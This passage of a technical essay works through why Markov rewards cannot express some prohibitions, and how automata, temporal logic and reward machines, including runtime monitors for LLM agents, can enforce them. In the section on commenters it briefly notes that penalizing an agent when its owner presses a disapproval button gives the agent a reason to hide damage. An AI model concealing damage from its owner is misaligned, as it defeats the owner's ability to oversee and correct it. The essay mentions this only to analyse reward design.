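In an endless run, the first part shrinks to zero. In a run that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also states. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. Adding the potential-based reward therefore does not change which policies are optimal.

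But for the same reason, it cannot prohibit anything. A robot that breaks the vase and leaves it broken loses 4.5 at first. On every later step it receives 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. These rewards have a total discounted value of 4.5, which cancels the initial loss. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the example of a navigation task in which the agent can die in lava. The potentials add the same total to episodes that end in the lava as to episodes that end at the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes them. The prohibition has to come from a term that changes the optimal policy, such as a penalty of 0.5 for every step the vase is broken. Potentials can then help the agent learn faster.

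A designer can also deliberately keep the potential of the last state. With γ = 1, the total is then Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is −5 if the vase starts intact and ends broken, and 0 if the robot breaks and mends it any number of times. This reward resembles Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint, except that it also rewards the robot for mending a vase that was broken when it arrived.

### What the present state leaves out

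Rewards on states work well for preventing lasting damage to things that the state records, such as a broken vase, a deleted file or oil on the floor. The damage is part of every later state until someone repairs it, so the agent keeps losing reward. This works without any record of how the damage happened, but the lack of such a record is a problem for several other concerns.

A reward based only on an object's condition does not depend on who damaged it. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90 per cent. A reward on the vase's condition treats both breakages alike. The researchers would prefer to compare the agent's effects with what was going to happen on that particular occasion, but they are unsure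 how to do this outside a simulation.

A reward on states can also fail to reflect how many incidents occurred. With a penalty of 0.5 for each step that something is broken and no discounting, three breakages that each last one step incur a total penalty of 1.5, the same as one breakage that lasts three steps. A penalty of 5 per breakage distinguishes the two cases, with totals of 15 and 5, but it can't permit the first breakage and forbid the second.

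The final state also doesn't show whether the agent destroyed something and then replaced it. Abbasloo and Cheng note that a reward for a correct final answer is the same whether a model kept a correct answer throughout or discarded it and found it again. They found that training for accuracy alone made such detours more common. Some measures of the agent's options can also miss replacements. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over future states. Krakovna and colleagues note that it can stay the same when the agent swaps one object on the belt for another, because the agent gains some options as it loses others.

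A reward cannot depend on features that the designer left out of the state. Even when the state contains the right features, the penalty may not depend on them. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of its waste. The agent may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen.

Commenters on Krakovna's post disagreed about how much of this information designers have to supply. Armstrong argued that an impact measure needs to distinguish a pedestrian who dies from a pigeon that flies off the road. Krakovna replied that a measure of lost options already does so, because killing the pedestrian eliminates more options. Koen Holtman doubted that adjusting constants in such a measure could capture how people value humans, pigeons and cats. Krakovna then agreed that some such distinctions are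 probably necessary, but thought agents might learn them by observing how people have arranged the world. Alex Turner added that a measure of the agent's own options would miss a broken vase on the other side of the planet. A reward on states can account for that vase, but only if the state includes it.

Holtman also mentioned giving the owner a button for expressing disapproval and penalizing the agent if the owner presses it, which avoids having to list the features in advance. The button covers anything the owner notices and dislikes, but it also gives the agent a reason to hide the damage.

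## Proofs that Markov rewards cannot express some prohibitions

The ban on entering the room twice permits a first visit and forbids a second. A short calculation shows that no Markov reward on the four states of the corridor world can express this ban.

### Counting the robot's moves

Let the robot take four steps, starting in H and always walking, so that the vase stays intact. Write w for the reward for waiting in H, e for entering M and x for leaving it. A Markov reward gives the same e for every entry, whatever the robot did earlier. Without discounting, three possible runs have these returns:

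H M H H H (one visit): e + x + 2w

H H H H H (no visit): 4w

H M H M H (two visits): 2e + 2x

One robot always makes one visit. Another tosses a fair coin and makes either no visit or two. The second robot's expected return is ½(4w) + ½(2e + 2x) = e + x + 2w, the same as the return for one visit. This is because both robots wait twice, enter once and leave once on average, and the expected return depends only on these averages. But the second robot breaks the ban half the time, while the first never does.

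A penalty for each entry can still rank the forbidden run last. If every entry scores −1 and every other move scores 0, the total is 0 for no visits, −1 for one visit and −2 for two. But the permitted first visit is penalized as much as the forbidden second one. If each visit also earns the robot a reward of 3, the robot will enter as often as it can when the penalty is below 3 and never enter when it is above 3. At exactly 3, it has no reason to prefer one visit to two.

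Discounting breaks the tie but doesn't make one visit the best option. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0, a visit is worth v = e + 0.9x at the moment the robot enters. One visit on the first step scores v. Two visits score v + 0.81v = 1.81v, so the coin-tosser averages 0.905v. One visit beats the coin toss only if v is positive, and in that case two visits score highest.

A clock in the state looks more promising, because the reward for entering can then vary with the time. The designer could fine an entry on step 3 but not on step 1. That separates the two robots, but it also fines a robot that waits and makes its first visit on step 3. No cleverer schedule of fines avoids this, as a comparison of four runs shows:

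| Step | H M H H H | H H H M H | H H H H H | H M H M H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enter | wait | wait | enter |
| 2 | leave | wait | wait | leave |
| 3 | wait | enter | wait | enter |
| 4 | wait | leave | wait | leave |

In every row, the two left-hand runs contain the same pair of moves as the two right-hand runs. So whatever the discount, and however the rewards vary with time,

G(HMHHH) + G(HHHMH) = G(HHHHH) + G(HMHMH)

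where G is the return. Only HMHMH breaks the ban. If the designer gives the three permitted runs the same value, HMHMH has that value too. A clock is enough only when the robot's schedule fixes the time of its first visit.

The task itself may help the designer penalize a second entry. Suppose the robot goes into M to fetch a parcel, and the state records whether the parcel is still there. A second entry then starts from a different state from the first, and the designer can penalize any entry made after the parcel has gone. This works because the parcel happens to serve as a record of the visit. If the robot comes out empty-handed, the state doesn't show that it has been in. If somebody else takes the parcel first, the reward penalizes the robot's first visit.

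### Three ways to define a task

Abel and colleagues proved the general result. In their setup, a designer, Alice, conveys a task to an agent, Bob, only through the rewards she writes. Alice can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs of a fixed length. Both rankings may leave some pairs unranked. All the policies are deterministic and memoryless, meaning that they choose one fixed action in each state.

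Under the strict criterion, a reward captures a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. A looser criterion lets acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. The fine of 1 per entry met the looser criterion for runs but not the strict one.

The theorem is that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which treats rewards as a language for stating goals, overstates this by claiming that every finite environment has a set of policies that no Markov reward can express. A counterexample is an environment with one state and two actions, where Alice can express any set of policies by giving a reward of 1 for the actions she accepts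 and 0 for the others.

The main counterexample has the logic of an exclusive "or". There are two states and two actions, and the agent should take one action in one state and the other action in the other. For example, a robot passes two shelves in a fixed order and puts a red or a blue folder on each, and its owner wants one folder of each colour. Write r₁ and b₁ for the rewards for red and blue at the first shelf, and r₂ and b₂ for those at the second. The returns are:

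red, blue: r₁ + γb₂

blue, red: b₁ + γr₂

red, red: r₁ + γr₂

blue, blue: b₁ + γb₂

As in the earlier equation for the four runs, the two acceptable returns have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable returns cannot both be higher than the unacceptable ones. If the owner objects only to two blue folders, a higher reward for red at both shelves easily meets the looser criterion, but the strict criterion still cannot be met.

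A Markov reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" for a related reason. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) state that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal. If moving left everywhere and moving up everywhere are both optimal from every cell of the grid, then left and up are both optimal moves in each cell, so a robot that switches from one to the other halfway is also optimal.

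A task that no Markov reward can express is not necessarily history-based. The robot with the folders needs no memory, because it can comply by always putting red on the first shelf and blue on the second. An inspector who can read its policy only has to check two entries, though one who watches a single run has to remember the first colour. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, history plays no part. The agent never leaves its starting state, and the task specifies what it should do in a state it cannot reach. Policies that differ only in that unreachable state produce identical runs, so even a reward on whole histories could not distinguish them.

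### Deciding whether a reward exists

Alice can find such arguments mechanically. For any policy, she can compute the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Since only the rewards are unknown, every requirement on the returns becomes a linear equation or inequality in the rewards.

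Abel and colleagues' algorithm requires all acceptable policies to have equal returns and to exceed the returns of unacceptable policies by at least a margin ε. A linear programming solver then maximizes ε. If the maximum is positive, the solver has found a suitable reward, and if not, none exists. For the four runs through the room, requiring equal returns forces the return of the unacceptable run HMHMH up to the same level, so ε cannot exceed 0.

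For sets of policies, the algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one only in the action they take in a single state. This is enough because changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering the return. If the starting policy is unacceptable, these changes must pass through a neighbour before they reach the acceptable set, so the starting policy's return is no higher than that neighbour's.

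The computation takes polynomial time in the length of the input, but the input can be long because an environment with n states and k actions has kⁿ deterministic policies. The rewards must also be allowed to take any value. If Alice may only use the rewards 0 and 1, deciding whether some reward satisfies a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in all cases.

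Alice also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues describe two environments that differ only in the effects of the actions. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The agent should take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. A reward on states can achieve this by favouring state 1 in the first environment or state 2 in the second, but no single reward on states works in both. A reward on state-action pairs would work in both, because Alice could reward the right action in each state directly. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for those rewards too.

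To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of a range of settings. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount of 0.95, and each set contained two of the 81 deterministic policies. In nearly all settings, some tasks were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the sets grew and as the policies within a set differed more. The exclusive-or example suggests why, since policies that differ in more states have more mixtures, all of which must also be optimal. More tasks were expressible under the looser criterion.

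These results show that the counterexamples are not rare, but they don't measure how often a ban that somebody actually wants cannot be expressed, because nobody chooses prohibitions by drawing policies at random. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used.

A second experiment concerned caution on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where moves slip sideways 35 per cent of the time. Only two policies counted as acceptable. Next to the fire, both move at right angles to the intended direction of travel and rely on slips to make progress. The algorithm found a reward for this pair, and a standard learning method quickly learned one of the two policies from it. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the same method learned slightly different behaviour. A Markov reward can therefore express even an unusual degree of caution when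 the danger is a particular location.

### Limits on how much risk to take

Many owners would accept a small risk to the vase. Suppose the robot should earn as much as it can while keeping the chance of breakage to at most 5 per cent per trip. As before, rushing earns 3 more than walking and breaks the vase with probability 0.2. A robot that rushes on a random quarter of its trips meets the limit exactly, since 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and earns 0.75 more per trip on average than if it always walked.

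No penalty for breakages makes rushing with probability 1/4 the single best choice. If the penalty for a breakage is c, a robot that rushes with probability q gains q(3 − 0.2c) on average. It does best to rush every time if c is below 15, and never to rush if c is above 15. If c is exactly 15, all values of q are equally good, including 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward usually cannot replace a rule for combining several reward functions, such as "maximize one reward, provided that the other reaches a threshold". Such a rule ranks all policies, and a Markov reward with the same states and discount can produce the same ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the original rewards. A threshold rule is not equivalent to a weighted sum, except in trivial cases where every policy meets the threshold, none does, or the two rewards rank policies identically.

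Srivastava and colleagues' limits on the expected frequency of side effects are threshold rules of this kind. The failure again does not depend on history, because a one-off penalty for breaking the vase and a reward for speed are both Markov. The robot that rushes a quarter of the time needs only random numbers to decide when to rush.

Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems applies to damage that gets worse as it accumulates. Suppose an owner considers two breakages four times as bad as one. The designer has a reward whose return is −D, where D is the discounted amount of damage, and wants one whose return is −D². Both returns rank runs in the same order. But for discounts of at least 0.5, the returns of two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable runs identically can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Since −D² is not related to −D in this way, no Markov reward produces it.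 The result depends on including all conceivable runs, because in an environment where only one path leads to each state, the state amounts to a complete history and a designer can attach any value to any run.

### The best policy or the whole ranking

Whether a Markov reward can express a prohibition depends on how much the reward is required to capture. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer can make any single deterministic, memoryless policy the only optimal one by setting the reward to 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. This method has limited use because the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward.

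Under Abel and colleagues' strict criterion for sets of policies, even the room ban is expressible, which may seem to contradict the proof at the start. Without the vase, a deterministic, memoryless robot only chooses whether to wait or enter in H and whether to stay or leave in M. Of the four resulting policies, only "enter and leave" breaks the ban, because the robot goes back and forth forever. A penalty of 1 for leaving M gives this policy a negative return and the other three a return of 0.

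Under the four policies, a robot that enters M must stay there for good. The prohibition allows it to enter once, leave and stay out, but none of the policies does this. The fine works only because the criterion leaves out the behaviour that an owner would most likely want.

| What the reward has to do | No second visit | At most 5 per cent breakage | One folder of each colour |
|---|---|---|---|
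| Make one acceptable deterministic policy optimal | possible | possible | possible |
| Make all acceptable deterministic policies optimal, and no others | possible | possible | impossible |
| Rank all memoryless policies, including random ones | impossible | impossible | impossible |

For the 5 per cent limit, the first two rows are possible because walking is the only deterministic policy within the limit, and a penalty above 15 makes walking optimal. The policy that rushes a quarter of the time appears only in the last row.

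Skalse and Abate prefer to judge a reward by how it ranks all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal one. A reward that correctly identifies only the best policy may misrank the imperfect policies that training produces. For a ban, though, most owners don't need a complete ranking. They care that policies that break the ban rank below policies that keep it, and may not mind how the reward orders policies within each group.

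Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of how badly a reward can rank suboptimal policies. An agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and the agent can jump down a level but not climb back. Pitis also assigns plausible values to several routes that change level. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that reproduce the values of the best continuations value the high path at −30 and the middle path at −20, which reverses their order. This reversal happens at every fixed discount.

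Pitis proves that this problem does not affect the optimum if preferences satisfy his seven axioms and an optimal policy exists. In that case, for any fixed discount below 1, there is a Markov reward with the same optimal policy and optimal values. To rank the other policies correctly as well, the discount may have to vary with the state and action, and it may exceed 1 for some state-action pairs.

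### Which preferences fit a Markov reward

Pitis first had to assume that preferences about the future do not depend on the past. The room ban violates that assumption. The robot can reach the same state by spending two steps in H or by spending them on a visit. Its owner minds whether it then waits or makes a visit only if it has already made one.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, turned this assumption into an axiom, which they call memorylessness. If two runs start where an earlier run ended, putting the earlier run in front of both must not change which is better. They add it to the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the standard conditions for describing someone's preferences by the expected value of a number:

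- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, when the alternative outcome is the same.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

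The room ban can satisfy all four. An owner can give each run the value −1 if it contains a second visit and 0 if it doesn't, and compare gambles by their expected value. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that such values can always be turned into a reward. The reward for each step is the amount by which it changes the value of the run so far. Here the robot would get −1 on its second entry and 0 at every other step. But computing this reward requires some of the run's history, and in general such a reward may depend on all of it.

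To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward with a discount that may vary from step to step represents them. If γ(t) may also exceed 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. In the room example, the difference in value between waiting and visiting is 0 when the robot has not been in M and positive when it has. Multiplying 0 by a factor cannot give a positive number, so a Markov reward cannot express the ban even with a varying discount.

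The exclusive-or task violates the fifth axiom in the same way, because the better colour at the second shelf depends on the colour at the first. The task about the unreachable state violates an earlier assumption by Bowling and colleagues, that preferences between policies depend only on the runs they produce. Pitis has an axiom to the same effect.

Threshold rules violate independence. With the 5 per cent limit, the owner prefers a robot that walks to one that rushes. Now suppose each robot keeps its usual behaviour on a random quarter of its trips and walks on the rest. The robot that sometimes rushes now has a 5 per cent risk, which is allowed, and it earns more, so the owner prefers it. The owner's preference has reversed, even though the added walking trips are the same for both robots. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and another in which a threshold rule violates continuity.

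One can read such results as a criticism of either the preferences or the rewards. Bowling and colleagues use the term "rationality axioms" and conclude that threshold rules don't always fit their notion of a goal. But legal limits on risk are familiar, and an owner who adopts one is unlikely to give it up because it violates the independence axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses the axioms to criticize the rewards, concluding that a single reward cannot encode a goal if it involves values that people cannot compare or cannot exchange for each other at any rate.

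### Bans that no gain can outweigh

A hard ban is the clearest case of refusing to trade one outcome off against another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies such bans through an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, there is one unsafe outcome, and any chance of it, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe prospect. This violates continuity, because no prospect that includes a chance of the unsafe outcome can be exactly as good as a safe one.

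If rushing broke the vase with probability 0.002 instead of 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 1,500 instead of 15 to stop the robot from rushing. For any finite penalty, some risk is small enough to make rushing worthwhile. A designer who knows the environment can still choose a large enough penalty, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that an ordinary reward may work in that case. Their result concerns preferences that must hold in every environment.

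They prove that such preferences need a reward with two components. The agent first minimizes the probability of the unsafe outcome and uses the ordinary return only to choose between equally safe policies. When every route carries some risk, the agent takes the least dangerous one, whereas a hard ban would rule them all out. If the discounts are below 1, some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. With a threshold rule, the agent may have to choose at random, as the quarter-time rusher does, and the best policy can depend on the starting state.

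The drawback is that the agent gives up any amount of task reward for the slightest gain in safety. It chooses a route with a 1 per cent risk over one with a 1.01 per cent risk, even if the safer route takes ten times as long. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore recommend the rule only where the owner refuses all trade-offs. In their model, nothing that happens after the unsafe outcome matters, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking another.

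The theorem for sequences of events also keeps the memorylessness axiom. Adding a second component makes it possible to rank safety above speed, but not to distinguish a second visit to the room from a first unless the state records the first visit.

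## Adding memory: temporal logic and automata

The entry counter that makes the room ban state-based is a finite automaton, which is a finite set of memory values with a starting value and a fixed update rule. The counter's values are 0, 1 and V, for "violated". It starts at 0 and changes only when the robot enters by moving from H to M. The first entry changes it to 1, and the second changes it to V, where it stays.

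The designer joins the world state and the memory value into a product state, such as (H, intact, 1). The robot can reach nine of the twelve combinations from (H, intact, 0). If u is the memory value and δ is the update rule, the transition probabilities are

p((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, s, a, s′), and 0 otherwise

The world behaves as before, and the memory updates deterministically in response, so the product is an ordinary MDP in which V marks the bad states.

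### The corridor again

Suppose the robot loses 1 on the step when the memory changes from 1 to V, every other reward is 0, and γ = 0.9. The four runs from the impossibility proof now have these returns:

| Run | Memory at each point | Return |
|---|---|---|
| H M H H H | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| H H H M H | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| H H H H H | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| H M H M H | 0, 1, 1, V, V | −0.81 |

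On the four world states, the returns of the first two runs always had the same sum as those of the last two. This equality depended on every entry on step 3 receiving the same reward. Now the step 3 entry starts from (H, intact, 0) in the second run and from (H, intact, 1) in the fourth, so the designer can penalize only the entry in the fourth run.

The product also gives the robot new policies. It can enter M from (H, intact, 0), leave, and then wait in (H, intact, 1) forever, which no deterministic, memoryless policy on the world states allowed. This works only if the robot's policy can use the memory value. If the designer uses the memory only to calculate the reward, the robot must still act the same way in the corridor before and after its first visit.

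The automaton determines when the robot has broken the ban, but the designer still has to set the penalty. Suppose each visit gives a reward of 3, there is no discounting, and the change from 1 to V carries a penalty of 4. One visit then totals 3 and two visits total 2, but three visits total 5, because the automaton is already at V and the third visit adds no penalty. The designer can fix this by applying the penalty of 4 to every visit after the first. The total for n ≥ 1 visits is then 3n − 4(n − 1) = 4 − n, which is highest for one visit. Ending the run at V also works.

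To impose a hard ban, the designer can remove the option of entering M when the memory is at 1. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) block actions this way in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, using rules about the past. They prove that an agent trained under such a block can still learn any optimal policy that satisfies the rules.

### Writing the ban as a formula

For more complicated bans, designers often write a formula and let a program build the automaton. Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) uses four operators that refer to the past:

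- "previously A": A was true one step ago.
- "once A": A is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- "always so far A": A is true now and was true at every earlier step.
- "A since B": B was true at some step up to now, and A has been true at every step after that.

Let "enter" be true on each step when the robot moves from H to M. The room ban is then

always so far ¬(enter ∧ previously once enter)

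The part in brackets is true exactly when the robot enters and has already entered before.

A program can check such a formula without storing the whole history, because each operator has a rule for updating its value from the previous step. "Once A" is true now if A is true now or "once A" was true one step ago, so a single bit is enough. "A since B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A since B" was true one step ago. The room ban needs one bit for whether there has been an entry and another for whether there has been a second. There can't be a second entry without a first, so only three combinations are possible, and these are the memory values 0, 1 and V.

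Nothing comes before the first step of a run, so "previously A" is false there for any A. If the robot starts in M, "in M, and previously not in M" is false at that step, but "in M, and not previously in M" is true, so only the second wording counts the start as a visit. PDDL3's "at-most-once" operator also counts it, so a robot that starts in M and leaves may not come back. An automaton for this operator that reads only whether the robot is in M needs four values: before the visit, during it, after it, and violated. The automaton above needs only three because the world state already records where the robot is.

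Other versions of temporal logic use future operators: "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". With these, the room ban is "always (enter → next always ¬enter)", which means that no entry is ever followed by another. The past and future versions of the ban forbid the same runs. Bacchus and colleagues preferred past operators because an agent should earn rewards for what has already happened, and a formula about the past has a definite truth value at every step.

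### Violations that a finite history can prove

The room ban is a safety property, which means that any violation is established by some finite part of the run and nothing later can undo it. Any rule of the form "at every step, F", where F concerns only the present and past, is a safety property, because the rule is irreversibly violated at the first step where F is false. Most bans have this form, since they forbid an event and an event happens at a particular step. Other examples are "the vase is never broken" and dont-disturb.

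No finite history proves a violation of the rule "whenever the robot moves the vase, it eventually puts it back" as long as the robot can still put the vase back. Even if the vase has been on the floor for a thousand steps, the robot may put it back on the next one. No finite history proves compliance either, because the robot may move the vase again later.

A deadline solves this problem. "The robot puts the vase back within ten steps" is a safety property, and checking it only requires enough memory to count to ten. The designer can also require the vase to be back at the end of the run, as Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint does.

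### Translating formulas into Markov rewards

Bacchus and colleagues introduced the decision process with non-Markovian rewards (NMRDP), which is an MDP except that the reward depends on the sequence of states so far. The designer lists formulas about the past and gives each a number, and at each step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. For example, a robot might earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. A negative number acts as a penalty. Giving "enter ∧ previously once enter" the value −4 subtracts 4 from the robot's reward for every entry after the first, as in the corrected penalty above.

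Their algorithm adds to each state the facts about the past that can affect present or future rewards. It finds these by working out, one step back at a time, what must have been true earlier for a formula to be true now. Suppose a guard robot is penalized for being in a vault if an alarm was ringing two steps earlier. The world has four states, since the robot is in or out of the vault and the alarm is ringing or silent. When the robot is outside, the penalty cannot apply at that step, so the algorithm only has to record whether the alarm was ringing one step ago. This gives two versions of each outside state. When the robot is in the vault, the algorithm must also record whether the alarm was ringing two steps ago, which gives four versions of each vault state. The expanded process has 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 states.

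Bacchus and colleagues prove that the expanded process is equivalent to the original. Matching runs have the same probabilities and rewards, so an optimal policy for the expanded process also gives an optimal policy for the original. If the reward formulas have total length L, the number of states grows by a factor of at most 2ᴸ.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The robot is penalized if it fails to prevent a second dose within that time. Whether a dose is permitted depends on when the patient took the previous one, so the state must record this.

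They also describe a trade-off between the work of translating the problem and the work of solving the result. The 1996 method tries to produce as few states as possible, which can take a long time. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove instead add yes-or-no variables to a compact description of the problem without listing its states. This translation is fast but may keep unnecessary history, so it relies on a solver that can ignore irrelevant variables. Thiébaux and colleagues expand only the states that the solver explores.

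Later researchers translated formulas into finite automata explicitly. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) do this for a more expressive logic, with examples such as always closing a door after opening it. In *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018) build an automaton for each formula, combine the automata with the world, solve the resulting MDP with any standard planner, and translate the solution back. They note that all the basic temporal operators of PDDL3 have automata, so a designer can write the room ban with "at-most-once" and use the same procedure.

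In the worst case, the size of the process that Camacho and colleagues build is doubly exponential in the length of a future-time formula, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) shows that past-time formulas avoid one of these exponentials. The two kinds of formula can express the same properties of finite runs, but converting one into the other takes a lot of computation, so a designer has to write the rule as a past-time formula from the start to get the benefit.

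### Reward machines

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, a finite automaton that also outputs rewards, and they developed it further in 2022. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, give its definition. A labelling function turns each step (s, a, s′) into a label. The machine has a finite set of memory values, a starting value, a function that gives the next memory value and a function that gives the reward. Both functions use only the current memory value and the label. For the room ban, they are:

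| Memory | Label | Next memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | enter | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | enter | V | −4 |
| V | enter | V | −4 |
| any | other | unchanged | 0 |

The designer can write this table directly or generate it from a formula. Learning algorithms can also use the table to compute what the reward would have been under each of the three memory values after the robot walks into M once, which gives them three training examples from one step. A later section covers trials of such methods.

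The machine depends on correct labels. If a faulty sensor reports an entry that didn't happen, the memory can reach V and stay there although the robot has complied. Several recent papers extend the basic design:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* does away with the labelling function. Its machines test conditions on the world state directly, such as whether the robot's position is inside M.
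- *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* allows random rewards, which an ordinary reward machine cannot represent because it outputs fixed numbers.
- *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from task descriptions in ordinary language. Its machines can have a rejecting state, which ends the run as soon as the agent reaches it. A designer could use V as the rejecting state.
- Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, handle rules about measured quantities and real time, such as "the temperature never stays above 80 degrees for more than five seconds". Their product state includes the readings of clocks.

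### Rules for software agents

Past-time rules also suit agents based on language models, which act by calling tools such as a file system or an email account. Definitions that compare the present state with the starting state could not express the rule "ask the owner before deleting", but it can be written as the past-time formula "delete → once asked" and checked with one bit of memory.

Such a check can happen before the agent acts. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tests rules that span several tool calls while the language model is still generating the next call, so the model cannot complete a forbidden one. When several agents work together, each may know only part of what has happened. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) therefore evaluates past-time rules on the part of the history visible to the agent making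 the choice. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that its monitor evaluates these rules correctly.

According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what LLM agents must and must not do. The survey also notes that standard temporal logics are limited because they only determine whether a system satisfies a property. A language model's output is partly random, so it is often more useful to know how probable a violation is.

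The single bit for "ask before deleting" would also let the agent delete every file after asking about only one. If the owner wants the agent to ask about each file separately, the memory needs one bit per file.

### How much memory a ban needs

Suppose the corridor leads to ten rooms and the robot may enter each at most once. As long as it complies, the memory has to record which rooms it has entered. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of rooms, and one more value for "violated" makes 1,025. No smaller automaton is possible, because for any two different sets, some room belongs to only one of them, and entering that room next is forbidden in one case and permitted in the other. With twenty rooms, the number rises to 1,048,577.

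To know which of the ten bans the robot has broken, the designer needs three values for each room, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The rule "make at most ten visits in total" needs only twelve values, one for each count from 0 to 10 and one for "violated".

Small changes in wording can matter just as much for rules about time. Suppose the robot may not enter the vault if the alarm rang exactly ten steps ago. The memory has to record whether the alarm was ringing at each of the last ten steps, because each of them will eventually be ten steps ago. This gives 1,024 possible combinations. Bacchus and colleagues use this kind of formula to show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. If the rule instead covers an alarm at any time in the last ten steps, the memory only needs the time since the last alarm. That takes eleven values, one for each of the ten steps and one for "longer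 ago or never".

A large number of memory values is not always a practical obstacle. A program can store the 1,024 sets of rooms as ten bits, and the 1997 method adds variables to the problem in this way. But a learning algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for every product state cannot reduce the number of estimates this way.

### Bans that no finite automaton can track

Under the rule "never discard more than you have added", a robot in a storeroom may throw away at most as many items as it has brought in. No finite automaton can check this rule if the number of items brought in has no limit.

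Suppose an automaton with k memory values could check this rule. Consider the k + 1 histories in which the robot adds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k items. There are more histories than memory values, so two of them must end with the same value. Say the robot has added i items in one and j in the other, with i smaller than j. If it then discards j items in both cases, it breaks the rule in the first but not in the second. The automaton had the same memory value before the discards and received the same labels during them, so it gives the same verdict in both cases and is wrong in one.

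A property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise it. The discarding rule is not regular, and neither is the 25 per cent limit in Srivastava and colleagues' puddle example. Both become regular if the designer sets an upper limit on the numbers involved. If the storeroom holds at most 50 added items, 52 memory values are enough, one for each surplus from 0 to 50 and one for "violated". Limiting the length of the run has the same effect.

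For the unlimited rule, the designer can add a counter with no maximum. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues describe earlier machines with counters and note that two counters are enough to make a machine as powerful as a general computer. Their own pushdown reward machines use a stack, a list where the machine can add or remove items only at the top. This suits rules about undoing things in reverse order. In their example, an agent walks through a maze to a treasure and has to return by the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes it on the way out.

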